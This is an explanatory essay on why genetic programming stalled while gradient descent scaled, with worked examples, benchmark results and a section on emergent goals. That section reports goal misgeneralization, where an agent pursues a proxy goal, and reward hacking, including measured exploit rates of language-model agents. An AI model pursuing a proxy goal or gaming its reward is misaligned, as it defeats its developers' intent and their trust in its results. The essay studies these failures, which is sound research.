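# Why Genetic Programming Stalled While Gradient Descent Scaled, and What That Implies for Emergent Goals

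## What are genetic programming, gradient descent and emergent goals?

Genetic programming (GP) produces computer programs by a kind of selective breeding. It generates a population of random programs, runs each on a task, scores the results, and builds the next population from altered and recombined copies of the programs that scored well. Researchers developed the method in the 1980s and early 1990s, and its leading advocate, the computer scientist John Koza, expected it to keep improving as computers grew faster. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single model whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers, called parameters. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest, and repeats.

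Today's large AI systems use deep learning and are trained by gradient descent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep learning adjusts the strengths of connections in a neural network when the network makes mistakes. Genetic programming (GP) stalled only in the sense that evolved programs stopped growing in size and generality. Engineers and scientists still use it successfully to find small formulas and designs.

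This divergence raises two questions. The first is how much of it comes from computing power, how much from how each method represents candidate solutions, and how much from the structure of the space each method searches. The second is a safety question, whether the choice of training method affects how likely a system is to acquire goals that its developers did not intend ("emergent" goals). Both answers depend on details of how the methods work, which a very small problem can show.

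### One generation of genetic programming

Suppose the task is to recover a formula from five measurements.

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 |

The numbers come from x² + x + 1, but the search is not given that formula. The target and the run that follows come from *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a teaching page from Koza's company, Genetic Programming Inc. The page measures error as the area between two curves. Here we use the error at five points, which is easier to check by hand and ranks the starting programs in the same order.

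GP usually represents a program as a tree. The user supplies the ingredients, which in this example are the variable x, constants between −5 and 5, and the four arithmetic operations. Operations sit at the branching points, and x and the constants sit at the tips. Division is "protected" and returns 1 when the divisor is zero, so that no randomly built program can crash. The computer then builds a population of random trees, with four in this example and thousands or millions in real use.

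An evolutionary search evaluates each tree by a single score, called its fitness. Here, fitness is the total distance between the program's outputs and the five measurements, so lower is better.

| Random program | Simplifies to | Errors at the five points | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 1, 1.25, 1, 0.25, 1 | 4.5 |
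| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 2, 1.25, 1, 1.25, 2 | 7.5 |

None of these programs is much good, but some are better than others, which is enough for selection to work. Selection picks parents at random, with better odds for programs with lower errors. Because the choice is random, weak programs can still breed and even the best one might not.

In the example, x + 1 passes unchanged into the next generation, while 2 + 0 is mutated. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen subtree with a new random one. Here it happens to replace the constant 2 with x ÷ x, which equals 1 everywhere. The program now computes the constant 1, and its error drops from 4.5 to 3.0.

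Subtree crossover between x + 1 and x² + 1 fills the remaining two places. Crossover picks a random point in each parent, cuts off the subtree below it, and swaps the two subtrees. Here it cuts x + 1 from the first parent, (x + 1) − 0, and the left-hand x from the second, 1 + (x × x). One child is x − 0, with an error of 7.5, worse than either parent. The other is 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which multiplies out to x² + x + 1 and has an error of zero, so the run stops.

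Real runs rarely end after one generation, and the teaching page calls the example contrived. In normal practice, crossover accounts for about 90% of the operations and mutation for about 1%. The tiny trees also made success more likely. Seven of the 25 ways to pair a cutting point in one parent with a cutting point in the other yield the target formula, although the scores 2.5 and 3.0 don't indicate which seven.

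### One step of gradient descent

Now fit a straight line, w·x + b, to the same five points. The model has two parameters, w and b. Its error, or loss, is the average squared gap between prediction and measurement:

L(w, b) = (1/5) Σ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)²

Start with both parameters at zero. Every prediction is then 0 and the loss is 2.925. The derivatives of the loss follow from ordinary calculus:

∂L/∂w = (2/5) Σ xᵢ(w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ) = −1

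∂L/∂b = (2/5) Σ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ) = −3

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising b lowers it three times as fast. Gradient descent multiplies each derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 0.1, b becomes 0.3, and the loss falls to 2.02. After twenty steps, w is about 0.88, b is about 1.48, and the loss is 0.183.

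One calculation gave a direction and a relative size of change for every parameter at once, without trial and error. But the loss can never fall below 0.175, its value at w = 1 and b = 1.5, because the formula can only produce a straight line. Gradient descent tunes the numbers inside a formula that a person has fixed beforehand, so it cannot add an x² term. GP found the x² term because it edits the formula itself.

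A neural network is also a fixed formula, but a flexible one that can have billions of parameters or more. Backpropagation makes gradient descent practical at that size by computing the loss's derivative for every parameter in one backward pass, from the error at the output towards the input. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes these derivatives on a random batch of the data at each step instead of on all of it. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) notes that developers typically use backpropagation both to train large language models and to fine-tune them afterwards.

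### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

Two other methods lie between GP and gradient descent, and their names cause a good deal of confusion.

A genetic algorithm (GA) selects among discrete candidates and varies them by mutation, often with crossover. In the classic form, each candidate is a fixed-length string, often of bits. GP extends the idea to programs. A candidate can also be the full list of a neural network's weights. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a GA this way on networks with more than four million parameters. The algorithm scores every weight vector in the population and keeps the top scorers as parents. It makes each new candidate by copying a random parent and adding random noise to all its weights, and it carries the best individual over unchanged. It uses no crossover. To fit the straight line, it would keep a population of (w,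 b) pairs and add noise to copies of the best ones.

Evolution strategies (ES) also begin by adding random noise to a parameter vector and scoring the results. What happens next is different. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, none of the noisy copies survives. The method combines them into a single update of the original vector θ:

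θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the i-th random perturbation, Fᵢ is its score, n is the number of perturbations, σ is the size of the noise and α is the learning rate. Perturbations with higher scores move the vector further in their direction.

We can compute this sum for the straight line, starting again at w = b = 0 with σ = 0.1 and using mirrored pairs of perturbations, as Salimans and colleagues did. The perturbation (0.1, 0.05) gives a loss of 2.6825, and its mirror image (−0.1, −0.05) gives 3.1825. The difference of 0.5, divided by twice σ, is 2.5, so this pair's estimate of the best direction is 2.5 × (1, 0.5), or (2.5, 1.25). The derivatives give the true direction as (1, 3), so the estimate is only roughly right. A second pair, along (−0.5, 1), gives (−1.25, 2.5). The average of the two estimates is (0.625, 1.875), which points in exactly the true direction. The match is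 exact because the perturbations are at right angles and of equal length; with random draws, it takes more pairs to get as close.

ES therefore estimates a gradient from scores alone, without computing derivatives, which makes it a zeroth-order method. Such and colleagues write that it "can be considered a gradient-based algorithm", in contrast to their own GA. Strictly, ES maximizes the average score over a small cloud of points around θ. This average is smooth even where the score itself jumps, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this point precise.

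Results for ES therefore can't be assumed to hold for GP, even though both methods use the terms "population" and "generation". In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a population of only 30 to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, but they were adjusting continuous weights in models that already worked. The ES update depends on a weighted sum of perturbations, and edits to a program tree, such as "replace this x" and "delete that constant", can't be summed. The constants in a tree are ordinary numbers, so ES or gradient descent could tune them, but neither method applies to the tree's structure.

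### Optimizer and representation

A comparison of GP with deep learning thus mixes differences in the optimizer (the procedure that changes the candidates) with differences in the representation (the form in which the candidates are written).

| Method | Representation | How candidates change | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Program tree | Selection, subtree crossover, mutation | Scores |
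| GA of Such and colleagues | Network weights | Selection, random noise | Scores |
| ES | Network weights | Step along an estimated gradient | Scores |
| Gradient descent | Network weights | Step along a computed gradient | Derivatives |

GP and gradient descent differ in every column, so if one scaled and the other did not, we can't tell from that alone whether the optimizer or the representation was responsible. The GA and ES rows help separate the two because these methods also use a neural network and differ from gradient descent only in the optimizer.

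The representation and optimizer together determine the search landscape, which consists of the candidates' scores and which candidates are one step apart. For the straight line, the landscape is a smooth bowl over the plane of w and b, with its lowest point at (1, 1.5). From anywhere else in the bowl, a short step downhill brings the line closer to its best fit. The landscape of trees has no such shape. The program 1 + (x × x) was one crossover away from a perfect answer only because the same population contained x + 1, which had the missing piece.

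Even a perfect score leaves something open. The formula

x² + x + 1 + x(x² − 1)(x² − ¼)

also passes through all five points, since the extra term is zero at each of them. At x = 2 the short formula gives 7 and the long one gives 29.5. A search that ends with a perfect score may return either, and which one it returns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well in training. A GP run that starts from small random trees will much more probably arrive at the short formula. A different optimizer, or a different representation, could lean another way.

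### Goals that training did not intend

When several formulas fit the data equally well, choosing the wrong one produces a bad prediction, but the same kind of mistake with a system that acts can produce competent behaviour aimed at the wrong goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing emergent goals. The base optimizer is the process that selects or adjusts the system. In machine learning this is usually gradient descent, but it can also be evolution. A shopkeeper who tries several window displays and keeps the one that sells the most is acting as a base optimizer, though the display itself has no goal.

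A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on an objective it represents internally, called its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) Suppose the shopkeeper uses the same sales figures to choose a manager. The manager makes plans, and those plans may serve the manager's bonus or a quiet life as well as the shop. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal process. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything, because a designer did the searching. The evolved program x² + x + 1 isn't a mesa-optimizer either, because it only computes a number.

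Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its total reward became increasingly negative.

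The cause is incomplete coverage in training. "Follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in order" earned the same reward there, just as the two formulas agreed at the five points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a stand-in like "follow the bot" a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone and do not require the system to represent a goal internally, so a case of it does not prove that the system is a mesa-optimizer.

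In reward hacking, a system scores well on a flawed reward without doing what its designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying another's homework but learns nothing. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language models working as agents with software tools, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

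The choice of optimizer may matter more directly for goal misgeneralization than for reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a misspecified task rather than a defect in the learning algorithm, though they add that a better algorithm can find loopholes that a worse one would miss. Any method that optimizes hard for a flawed score can produce reward hacking. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) observe that the other preconditions for goal misgeneralization, a varied training environment and a proxy that tracks the reward, hold for almost every real-world problem. They conclude that the outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and training algorithm favour the proxy. If so, two optimizers with different biases could start with the same network, task and correct reward and still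 produce systems with different goals.

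## What did genetic programming achieve, and where did its progress slow?

The idea of evolving programs is almost as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described three kinds of search that might lead to an intelligent machine: one based on logic, one based on accumulated knowledge, and a "genetical or evolutionary search by which a combination of genes is looked for", with survival as the criterion. The report was published only after Turing's death, according to William Langdon, who helps maintain the field's bibliography. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, notes that Turing did not foresee a population of candidates or anything like sexual recombination. John Holland's work on genetic algorithms added the population in 1975.

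Breeding programs is harder than breeding strings of bits, because swapping arbitrary pieces of two programs, a form of crossover, usually produces nonsense. Nichael Cramer ran into this problem in a 1985 paper. According to Langdon's notes on it, Cramer first wrote programs as lists of statements in a small language called JB, where crossover worked poorly. A second language, TB, nested the statements, so each program formed a tree and crossover could swap whole subtrees. Cramer used TB to evolve a program that multiplied numbers, and had to cut off programs that ran too long.

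Koza's 1992 book, *Genetic Programming*, turned this into a general method and claimed that people can restate virtually any problem in artificial intelligence as a search for a computer program, and that GP can carry out that search successfully. The first claim doesn't depend on evolution, since training a neural network is also a kind of search for a program. Experience could confirm or refute only the second claim.

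### Seventy-six human-competitive results

By 2010 Koza could list 76 "human-competitive" results from GP. A result qualifies if it meets any one of eight criteria:

- A: it matches or improves on an invention that someone has patented, or would merit a patent today.
- B: it equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal published as new.
- C: it equals or beats an entry in an archive that recognized experts maintain.
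- D: it deserves publication as a new scientific result, whatever its origin.
- E: it equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people had made repeated progress.
- F: it equals or beats something that its field considered an achievement at the time of discovery.
- G: it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- H: it wins or holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs that people wrote.

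Several of these criteria judge a result by the standards of the past. A filter patented in 1917 counts under A even though textbooks now include it. None of the criteria depends on the evolved program's size or on whether it can do more than one job.

On those terms, the record is impressive. Thirty-one of the results involved patents. In 29 of them, GP duplicated the function of a patented invention or infringed the patent, and in the other two it produced inventions new enough to patent. These were a set of rules for tuning a standard type of industrial controller and a group of controllers with a new design. Other researchers evolved wire antennas, lens systems and quantum algorithms, including an algorithm that beat any classical method on a standard test problem. An evolved team of simulated footballers finished mid-table among 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup.

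The low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones, shows how such a design comes about. The evolved program is a list of instructions for building the circuit, starting from a single wire and inserting components one by one. A simulator then tests the finished circuit and scores it. In Koza's run, the best circuit in the first random generation had one working part, a capacitor that drained some of the signal to ground. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with one capacitor and one inductor, and it infringed George Campbell's 1917 patent.

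Koza found the same pattern in lenses and controllers. The best random design nearly always has very few working parts, because parts must be connected correctly and have values that suit one another, and the chance of this happening at random shrinks quickly as parts are added. Selection therefore has to start from very simple designs, and the finished designs were still small. The filter had 14 components, and an optical system that infringed a 1940 patent had four lenses.

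GP also often produced solutions that differed from human ones. Koza's group gave it the specifications of six recently patented circuits and six patented lens systems. In each set, only one evolved design infringed the patent. The other ten met their specifications in a different way, either by working around the wording of the patent or by using another design altogether. Koza attributes this to the fitness measure, which left out many of the considerations, conscious or not, that had guided the original inventor.

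### Koza's argument from computing power

Koza based his optimism on the growth in his group's computing power. Between 1987 and 2002, the group used five systems, each about ten times as powerful as the one before.

| System | Years | Petacycles per day | Gain over previous row | Human-competitive results | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | – | 0 | Toy problems |
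| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 22 | 12 | 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 2 | Circuit layout, signals over time |
| 1,000 Pentium IIs | 2000–2002 | 30 | 9.4 | 12 | 21st-century patented inventions |
| The same, in 29-day runs | 2002 | 30 | 9.3 | Not listed separately | Two patentable inventions |

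The machines alone account for a 13,900-fold speed-up. For the last row, the group let the largest machine run for about a month instead of the usual three or four days. Koza counts that as another order of magnitude and puts the total increase at 130,660 to 1. (The published factors multiply to a slightly different number.) Koza compares these five orders of magnitude with five grades of result: toy problems, human-competitive results without a patent, 20th-century patented inventions, 21st-century patented inventions, and patentable new inventions. He concludes that GP can turn exponentially growing computing power into better results.

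Koza expected genetic programming to produce more and more results, and more intricate ones, as computers got faster. Each circuit that matched a post-2000 patent had taken a run of 80 hours, or about 10¹⁷ cycles. If computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, as Moore's law suggested, the same run would take 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The grades are qualitative, and a later patent doesn't necessarily cover a harder design. The number of results also didn't rise steadily with computing power. The Pentium machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec but produced the same number. Over those 15 years the researchers also gained experience and chose which problems to try on each machine, so skill, ambition and computing power all grew together. The list leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate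 a success rate.

A more basic gap is that no curve relates computing power to the size of the evolved program. To draw one, somebody would have to run the same family of problems with several amounts of computing power and record the size of the largest working design each produced. Koza acknowledges that simulators, not the evolutionary algorithm, used most of the computer time in most of the projects, so extra computing power could have gone into slower and more realistic tests of designs that were no bigger. The 48-minute calculation shows only that an old run becomes quick to repeat, not what a run a hundred times larger would find.

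Moore's law also explains only part of the growth. Doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 1,000 in 15 years, and the rest came from buying more processors and running them longer. Developers of neural networks later did much more of both. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, cite an estimate of over 100 million petaFLOP, or 10²³ arithmetic operations, for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Koza's month-long runs used a little under 10¹⁸ cycles. A cycle is not the same as an arithmetic operation, but the gap is about five orders of magnitude, as large as the whole increase in the table. We therefore can't infer from Koza's results what GP would have done with as much computation as neural networks received.

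### What a longer program costs

An early attempt to measure how genetic programming scales gives some reason to doubt that a bigger budget would have been enough. Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, observed that people had evolved sorting programs but never an operating system or a database, and asked how quickly the difficulty grows.

Stimpson's first experiment used GP to evolve programs that sort a list of numbers in different languages. A person could write the sorting program in three statements in the richest language and 12 in a more primitive one. With two variables available to the program, GP needed a median of 242 generations in the richest language and 34,934 in the more primitive one, so a program four times as long took 144 times as many generations. With ten variables, Stimpson puts the increase at 48 times as many generations.

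Stimpson also generated large numbers of random programs and counted how many happened to work. This gives the density D, the fraction of all possible programs that solve the task. When only the number of variables changed, the number of generations G roughly followed

G ∝ 1/√D

If working programs become 100 times rarer, evolution needs about ten times as many generations, while random sampling needs 100 times as many attempts, so selection helps more on harder problems. In the primitive language, about one random program in 31 million worked, and evolution found one after testing about 700,000. In the rich language, one in 760 worked, and evolution tested about 4,800, at 20 programs per generation, so random sampling would have been quicker.

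D fell by a factor of 40,000 between the two languages. If every nine extra statements multiplied the work by 144, as they did here, Koza's entire 130,660-fold increase in computing would allow only about 21 more statements. Two data points from populations of 20 programs can't establish such a rate, but they show how an exponential increase in computing could produce only a steady, modest increase in program length.

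More processors don't necessarily solve this either. In the rich language, doubling the population roughly halved the number of generations, so the total work stayed about the same. In another primitive language, which Stimpson thought behaved oddly in other respects, a population 64 times as large cut the number of generations only sixfold, so the total number of programs tested rose more than tenfold.

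The rate also depends on the problem. Stimpson built some artificial tasks from n parts that the search could improve independently, and on these the number of generations grew only about as fast as n ln n. When the score rewards each part separately, evolution can assemble a large solution piece by piece. In an ordinary program the parts usually depend on one another, and half of a sorting routine may score zero.

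### Evolving ordinary software

Koza's list collects successes, while a fixed set of problems also shows failures. GP researchers adopted two such sets after the forecast. PSB1, the first Program Synthesis Benchmark suite, dates from 2015 and has 29 problems from introductory programming textbooks. PSB2 followed in 2021 with 25 more. *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (2023) describes PSB2 as the more realistic and challenging of the two, with problems from programming competitions and courses. One PSB2 task is to reverse every word of five or more letters in a sentence. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) compares the PSB1 problems to the individual functions in real software, which programmers try to keep short. These suites therefore test whether GP can write one function, not a whole application.

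Genetic programming (GP) can often solve benchmark programming problems, but not reliably. On PSB1, *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) reports that GP had solved some problems in more than 75 runs out of 100 and others in around 25. Some of the progress came from better selection rather than faster machines. Lexicase selection chooses parents by their results on individual test cases instead of adding all the errors into one score, so a program can survive if it is the only one that handles a difficult case. Hernandez and colleagues report that the standard version solved 13 of the 25 PSB2 tasks, while a version that used only a sample of the test cases at a time solved 17.

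*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) was the first study to compare GP on these suites with a code-writing language model, GitHub Copilot. Copilot received a written description of each task and could make up to ten suggestions, while GP worked from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Hernandez and colleagues later compared PushGP, one of the strongest GP systems, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and varied what GPT-4o received.

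| Comparison | Tasks | Solved by GP | Solved by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobania and colleagues, PSB1 | 29 | 25 | 24 |
| Sobania and colleagues, PSB2 | 25 | 17 | 15 |
| Hernandez and colleagues, PSB2, examples only | 25 | 17 | 15 |
| Hernandez and colleagues, PSB2, description only | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| Hernandez and colleagues, PSB2, both | 25 | 17 | 18 |

GP was less reliable than these similar totals suggest. In the 2021 comparison, GP got credit for a task if any run in any published paper had solved it, and a typical paper made 100 runs per task. On the six PSB2 tasks that GP solved and Copilot did not, GP succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs. Hernandez and colleagues made 100 attempts per task with each system, using 200 examples. PushGP succeeded more than half the time on five tasks, while GPT-4o did so on 14 when given descriptions and examples. On the word-reversing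 task, PushGP failed all 100 times, while GPT-4o succeeded 52 times from examples alone and every time when it had the description.

The language models also had advantages. A written description often reveals how to solve the task. Sobania and colleagues suspected that some of the tasks were in Copilot's training data, because it could complete the description of a coin-counting problem from its first five words. When they changed the arithmetic in another task, though, Copilot followed the changes correctly. GP is still useful when people have many examples but no good description of the task, and PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o did not solve with any prompt tried.

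The trend matters for Koza's forecast. Hernandez and colleagues report that Copilot reached 20 of the 25 PSB2 tasks in a later test, *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024). GP reached 17 in 2021 and 17 again in 2025. The 2025 experiment used much the same algorithm as the earlier record, so it doesn't prove that GP had reached its limit. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, well behind current ones, and language models have long been used on software far larger than a homework exercise. In 2021 Sobania and colleagues found that GP systems could still take days to produce a single function, and that the code was often bloated with parts that did nothing useful. They judged GP not yet ready for practical programming.

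Neither comparison gave both methods the same computing power. A PushGP run in the 2025 experiment evolved a population of 1,000 programs for up to 1,200 generations, which took far less computation than training GPT-4o. Hernandez and colleagues recommend giving GP a computing budget equal to that used to train and run a language model, but they leave that experiment to future work.

### Where genetic programming stayed competitive

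GP has held up much better in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Users want a short formula here because a scientist can read it and check it against theory.

The standard benchmark, SRBench, appeared in 2021. It compared 14 symbolic regression methods with seven conventional machine-learning methods on 122 datasets without a known formula, and added 100 datasets generated from physics equations (*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, 2025). In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues expanded the comparison to 25 symbolic regression methods, including neural networks, cut the number of datasets to 24, and ran each method 30 times per dataset. No method was best on every dataset, but several of the top scorers on the datasets without a known formula were forms of GP.

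On the 12 datasets drawn from science, the formulas closest to the accepted laws were small, with between three and 29 components, counting every operation, variable and constant. Only one method, an evolutionary one, recovered an accepted law of physics or astronomy in its original form. That law was Leavitt's relation between the period and brightness of certain stars, which has three components. Elsewhere the methods found formulas that were either more complicated and more accurate than the accepted law, or simpler and less accurate. Because the data were noisy, the extra accuracy sometimes came only from fitting the noise.

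A newer comparison, *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It tested 15 methods on 50 tasks, with a limit of three hours per run. PySR, an evolutionary program, came second both in accuracy and in recovering the correct formula. A method based on tree search was the most accurate, and a hybrid that includes a neural network was best at recovery. Two methods that used language models scored well below PySR on accuracy, though they ran on Llama, which is not among the strongest models. The comparison mostly used default settings, so tuning could change the rankings.

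However, the successful programs now differ somewhat from the GP in Koza's book. Early GP had to find the constants in a formula by chance, so a good structure could die out because it had a bad constant. Aldeia and colleagues found that most of the top methods now use evolution to generate the structure and then adjust the constants with a separate local search. GPZGD, one of the leading GP programs, adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent.

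The difference in performance can be large. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PySR, which alternates between evolving, simplifying and tuning its formulas, scored 70 out of 100 for accuracy on data like that used in training. gplearn, a classic implementation of GP that does no such tuning, scored 31. The scale is logarithmic and spans 14 orders of magnitude, so PySR's error was nearly 300,000 times smaller on average. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to tuning.

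## How much more does a gradient tell a search than a fitness score does?

Gradient descent works well for tuning a formula's constants because a gradient shows how each parameter affects the error and which way to change it. A fitness score can rank one program above another, but it doesn't show which part of a program causes the error or how to change that part. The size of this advantage depends on how much computation a gradient takes and how many scores are needed to replace one.

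### The price of a gradient

A simple example is a network with two weights, which multiplies an input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get a prediction. With x = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, h is 2 and the prediction is 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1.

Backpropagation starts at the error and works towards the input. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. Multiplying this 2 by h gives 4, the derivative for w₂. Multiplying the same 2 by w₂ gives 6, the derivative for h, and multiplying that 6 by x gives 12, the derivative for w₁. No step repeats an earlier calculation. In a deep network, each layer passes one list of derivatives back to the layer before it, and the earlier layer's derivatives can be computed without any other information from the later layers.

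A full-sized layer multiplies n inputs by an m × n table of weights, which takes mn multiplications. The backward pass takes one multiplication per weight to find that weight's derivative, and another mn to find the derivatives of the layer's inputs, so it takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Together the two passes take about as much computation as three forward evaluations, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. Kitano (1990), in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, used a slightly lower figure, counting one forward evaluation as half of a backpropagation cycle.

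With scores alone, the obvious way to estimate the gradient is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network. For 7 billion weights, that takes 7 billion evaluations, instead of the equivalent of three with backpropagation.

Backpropagation needs a usable derivative at every step between the weights and the loss, which rules out edits such as replacing the constant 2 in a program tree with x ÷ x. It also has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass uses them. *CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang) gives this memory use as the reason for fine-tuning language models with zeroth-order methods instead. It also reports that these methods make slow or unstable progress because their gradient estimates are so noisy. Changing only the most informative parameters could help, but they are hard to identify when each test of the model returns a single number.

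A fitness test can return more than a single score. Lexicase selection, for example, uses the result of each test case separately. But even a complete list of results shows only how the program behaved, not which of its parts to change.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

ES makes a useful yardstick because it estimates from scores what backpropagation calculates exactly. Let f(θ) be the score of a network with d parameters, and let ε be a list of d independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. ES maximizes the average score of a cloud of points around θ:

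J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

Write x for the perturbed vector θ + σε. Its probability density p(x) is a bell curve centred on θ, proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²), and J is the integral of f(x)p(x) over all x. Moving θ shifts the bell curve but leaves f alone, so we only have to differentiate p. Its derivative with respect to θ is p(x) × (x − θ)/σ², which equals p(x) × ε/σ. This gives

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[f(θ + σε) ε]

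Replacing the exact average with an average over N random draws gives the ES update. The derivation never differentiates f, so f can be computed by a program that uses only whole numbers.

To find out how good the estimate is, suppose that the score is linear over the distance the perturbations reach, with true gradient g. Then f(θ + σε) = f(θ) + σ(g·ε). The constant f(θ) carries no information about direction, and mirrored pairs cancel it. What remains is

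ĝ = (1/N) Σ (g·εᵢ) εᵢ

The sum weights each perturbation in proportion to the slope along it. Each perturbation has one component, u, along the gradient and d − 1 components at right angles to it.

- Along the gradient, each term contributes |g|u². Since u² averages 1, the estimate has the right length in this direction on average.
- At right angles, each term contributes |g|u times d − 1 unrelated random numbers. These average to zero, but with finitely many perturbations they don't cancel completely. Their expected squared length is |g|²(d − 1)/N.

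Adding the small random variation along the gradient itself, the expected squared error of the estimate is |g|²(d + 1)/N. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove the same formula. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, is therefore about

cos ≈ √(N/(N + d))

For N = 30 and d = 7 billion, the cosine is about 0.00007. A million perturbations would raise it to 0.012, and reaching 0.5 would take 2.3 billion. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same result as a ratio of distances, with a step estimated from 30 perturbations moving about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The scores from those perturbations measure the slope along only 30 directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions.

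### How the cost grows with the number of parameters

A poor direction matters less if each step takes few evaluations, so we need to convert the cosine into a total number of evaluations. On a bowl-shaped loss that curves equally in every direction, gradient descent with the right step size reaches the bottom in one step. The best step along another direction removes a fraction cos² of the remaining loss, which for ES is N/(N + d). ES therefore needs roughly (N + d)/N steps to cut the loss to about a third. Each step takes N evaluations, so the total is about N + d.

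For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is at least 7 billion evaluations. Raising N from 30 to a million barely changes this total. It only lets more evaluations run at the same time, which helps if many processors are available.

More general theorems agree with this estimate. *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) proved that random-perturbation methods usually need at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent on convex problems, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) studied noisy convex problems in which the method compares two scores per step. It found that the lack of derivatives makes the error √d times as large after a given number of steps, and that no method with the same information can do substantially better. The error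 in these problems is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so reaching the same error without derivatives again takes about d times as many steps.

*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes scepticism about using such methods on modern networks to results like these. But the guarantees cover the worst case, in which every parameter may matter equally.

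Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) uses learning theory to study the limits of selection. In Valiant's model, an organism computes some function of its circumstances, such as when to switch on a gene, and its fitness is the average agreement between that function and an ideal one. Each generation tries a limited number of mutants and selects among them using fitness estimates from a limited number of experiences. A class of functions is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal without the number of generations, mutants or experiences growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

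Valiant proved that an algorithm that uses only statistical averages over the data can learn anything evolvable in this sense. Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) showed that evolution in this model can learn exactly the functions that an algorithm can learn when given only how strongly each guess correlates with the target. Evolution is thus a restricted form of learning that cannot produce some learnable functions.

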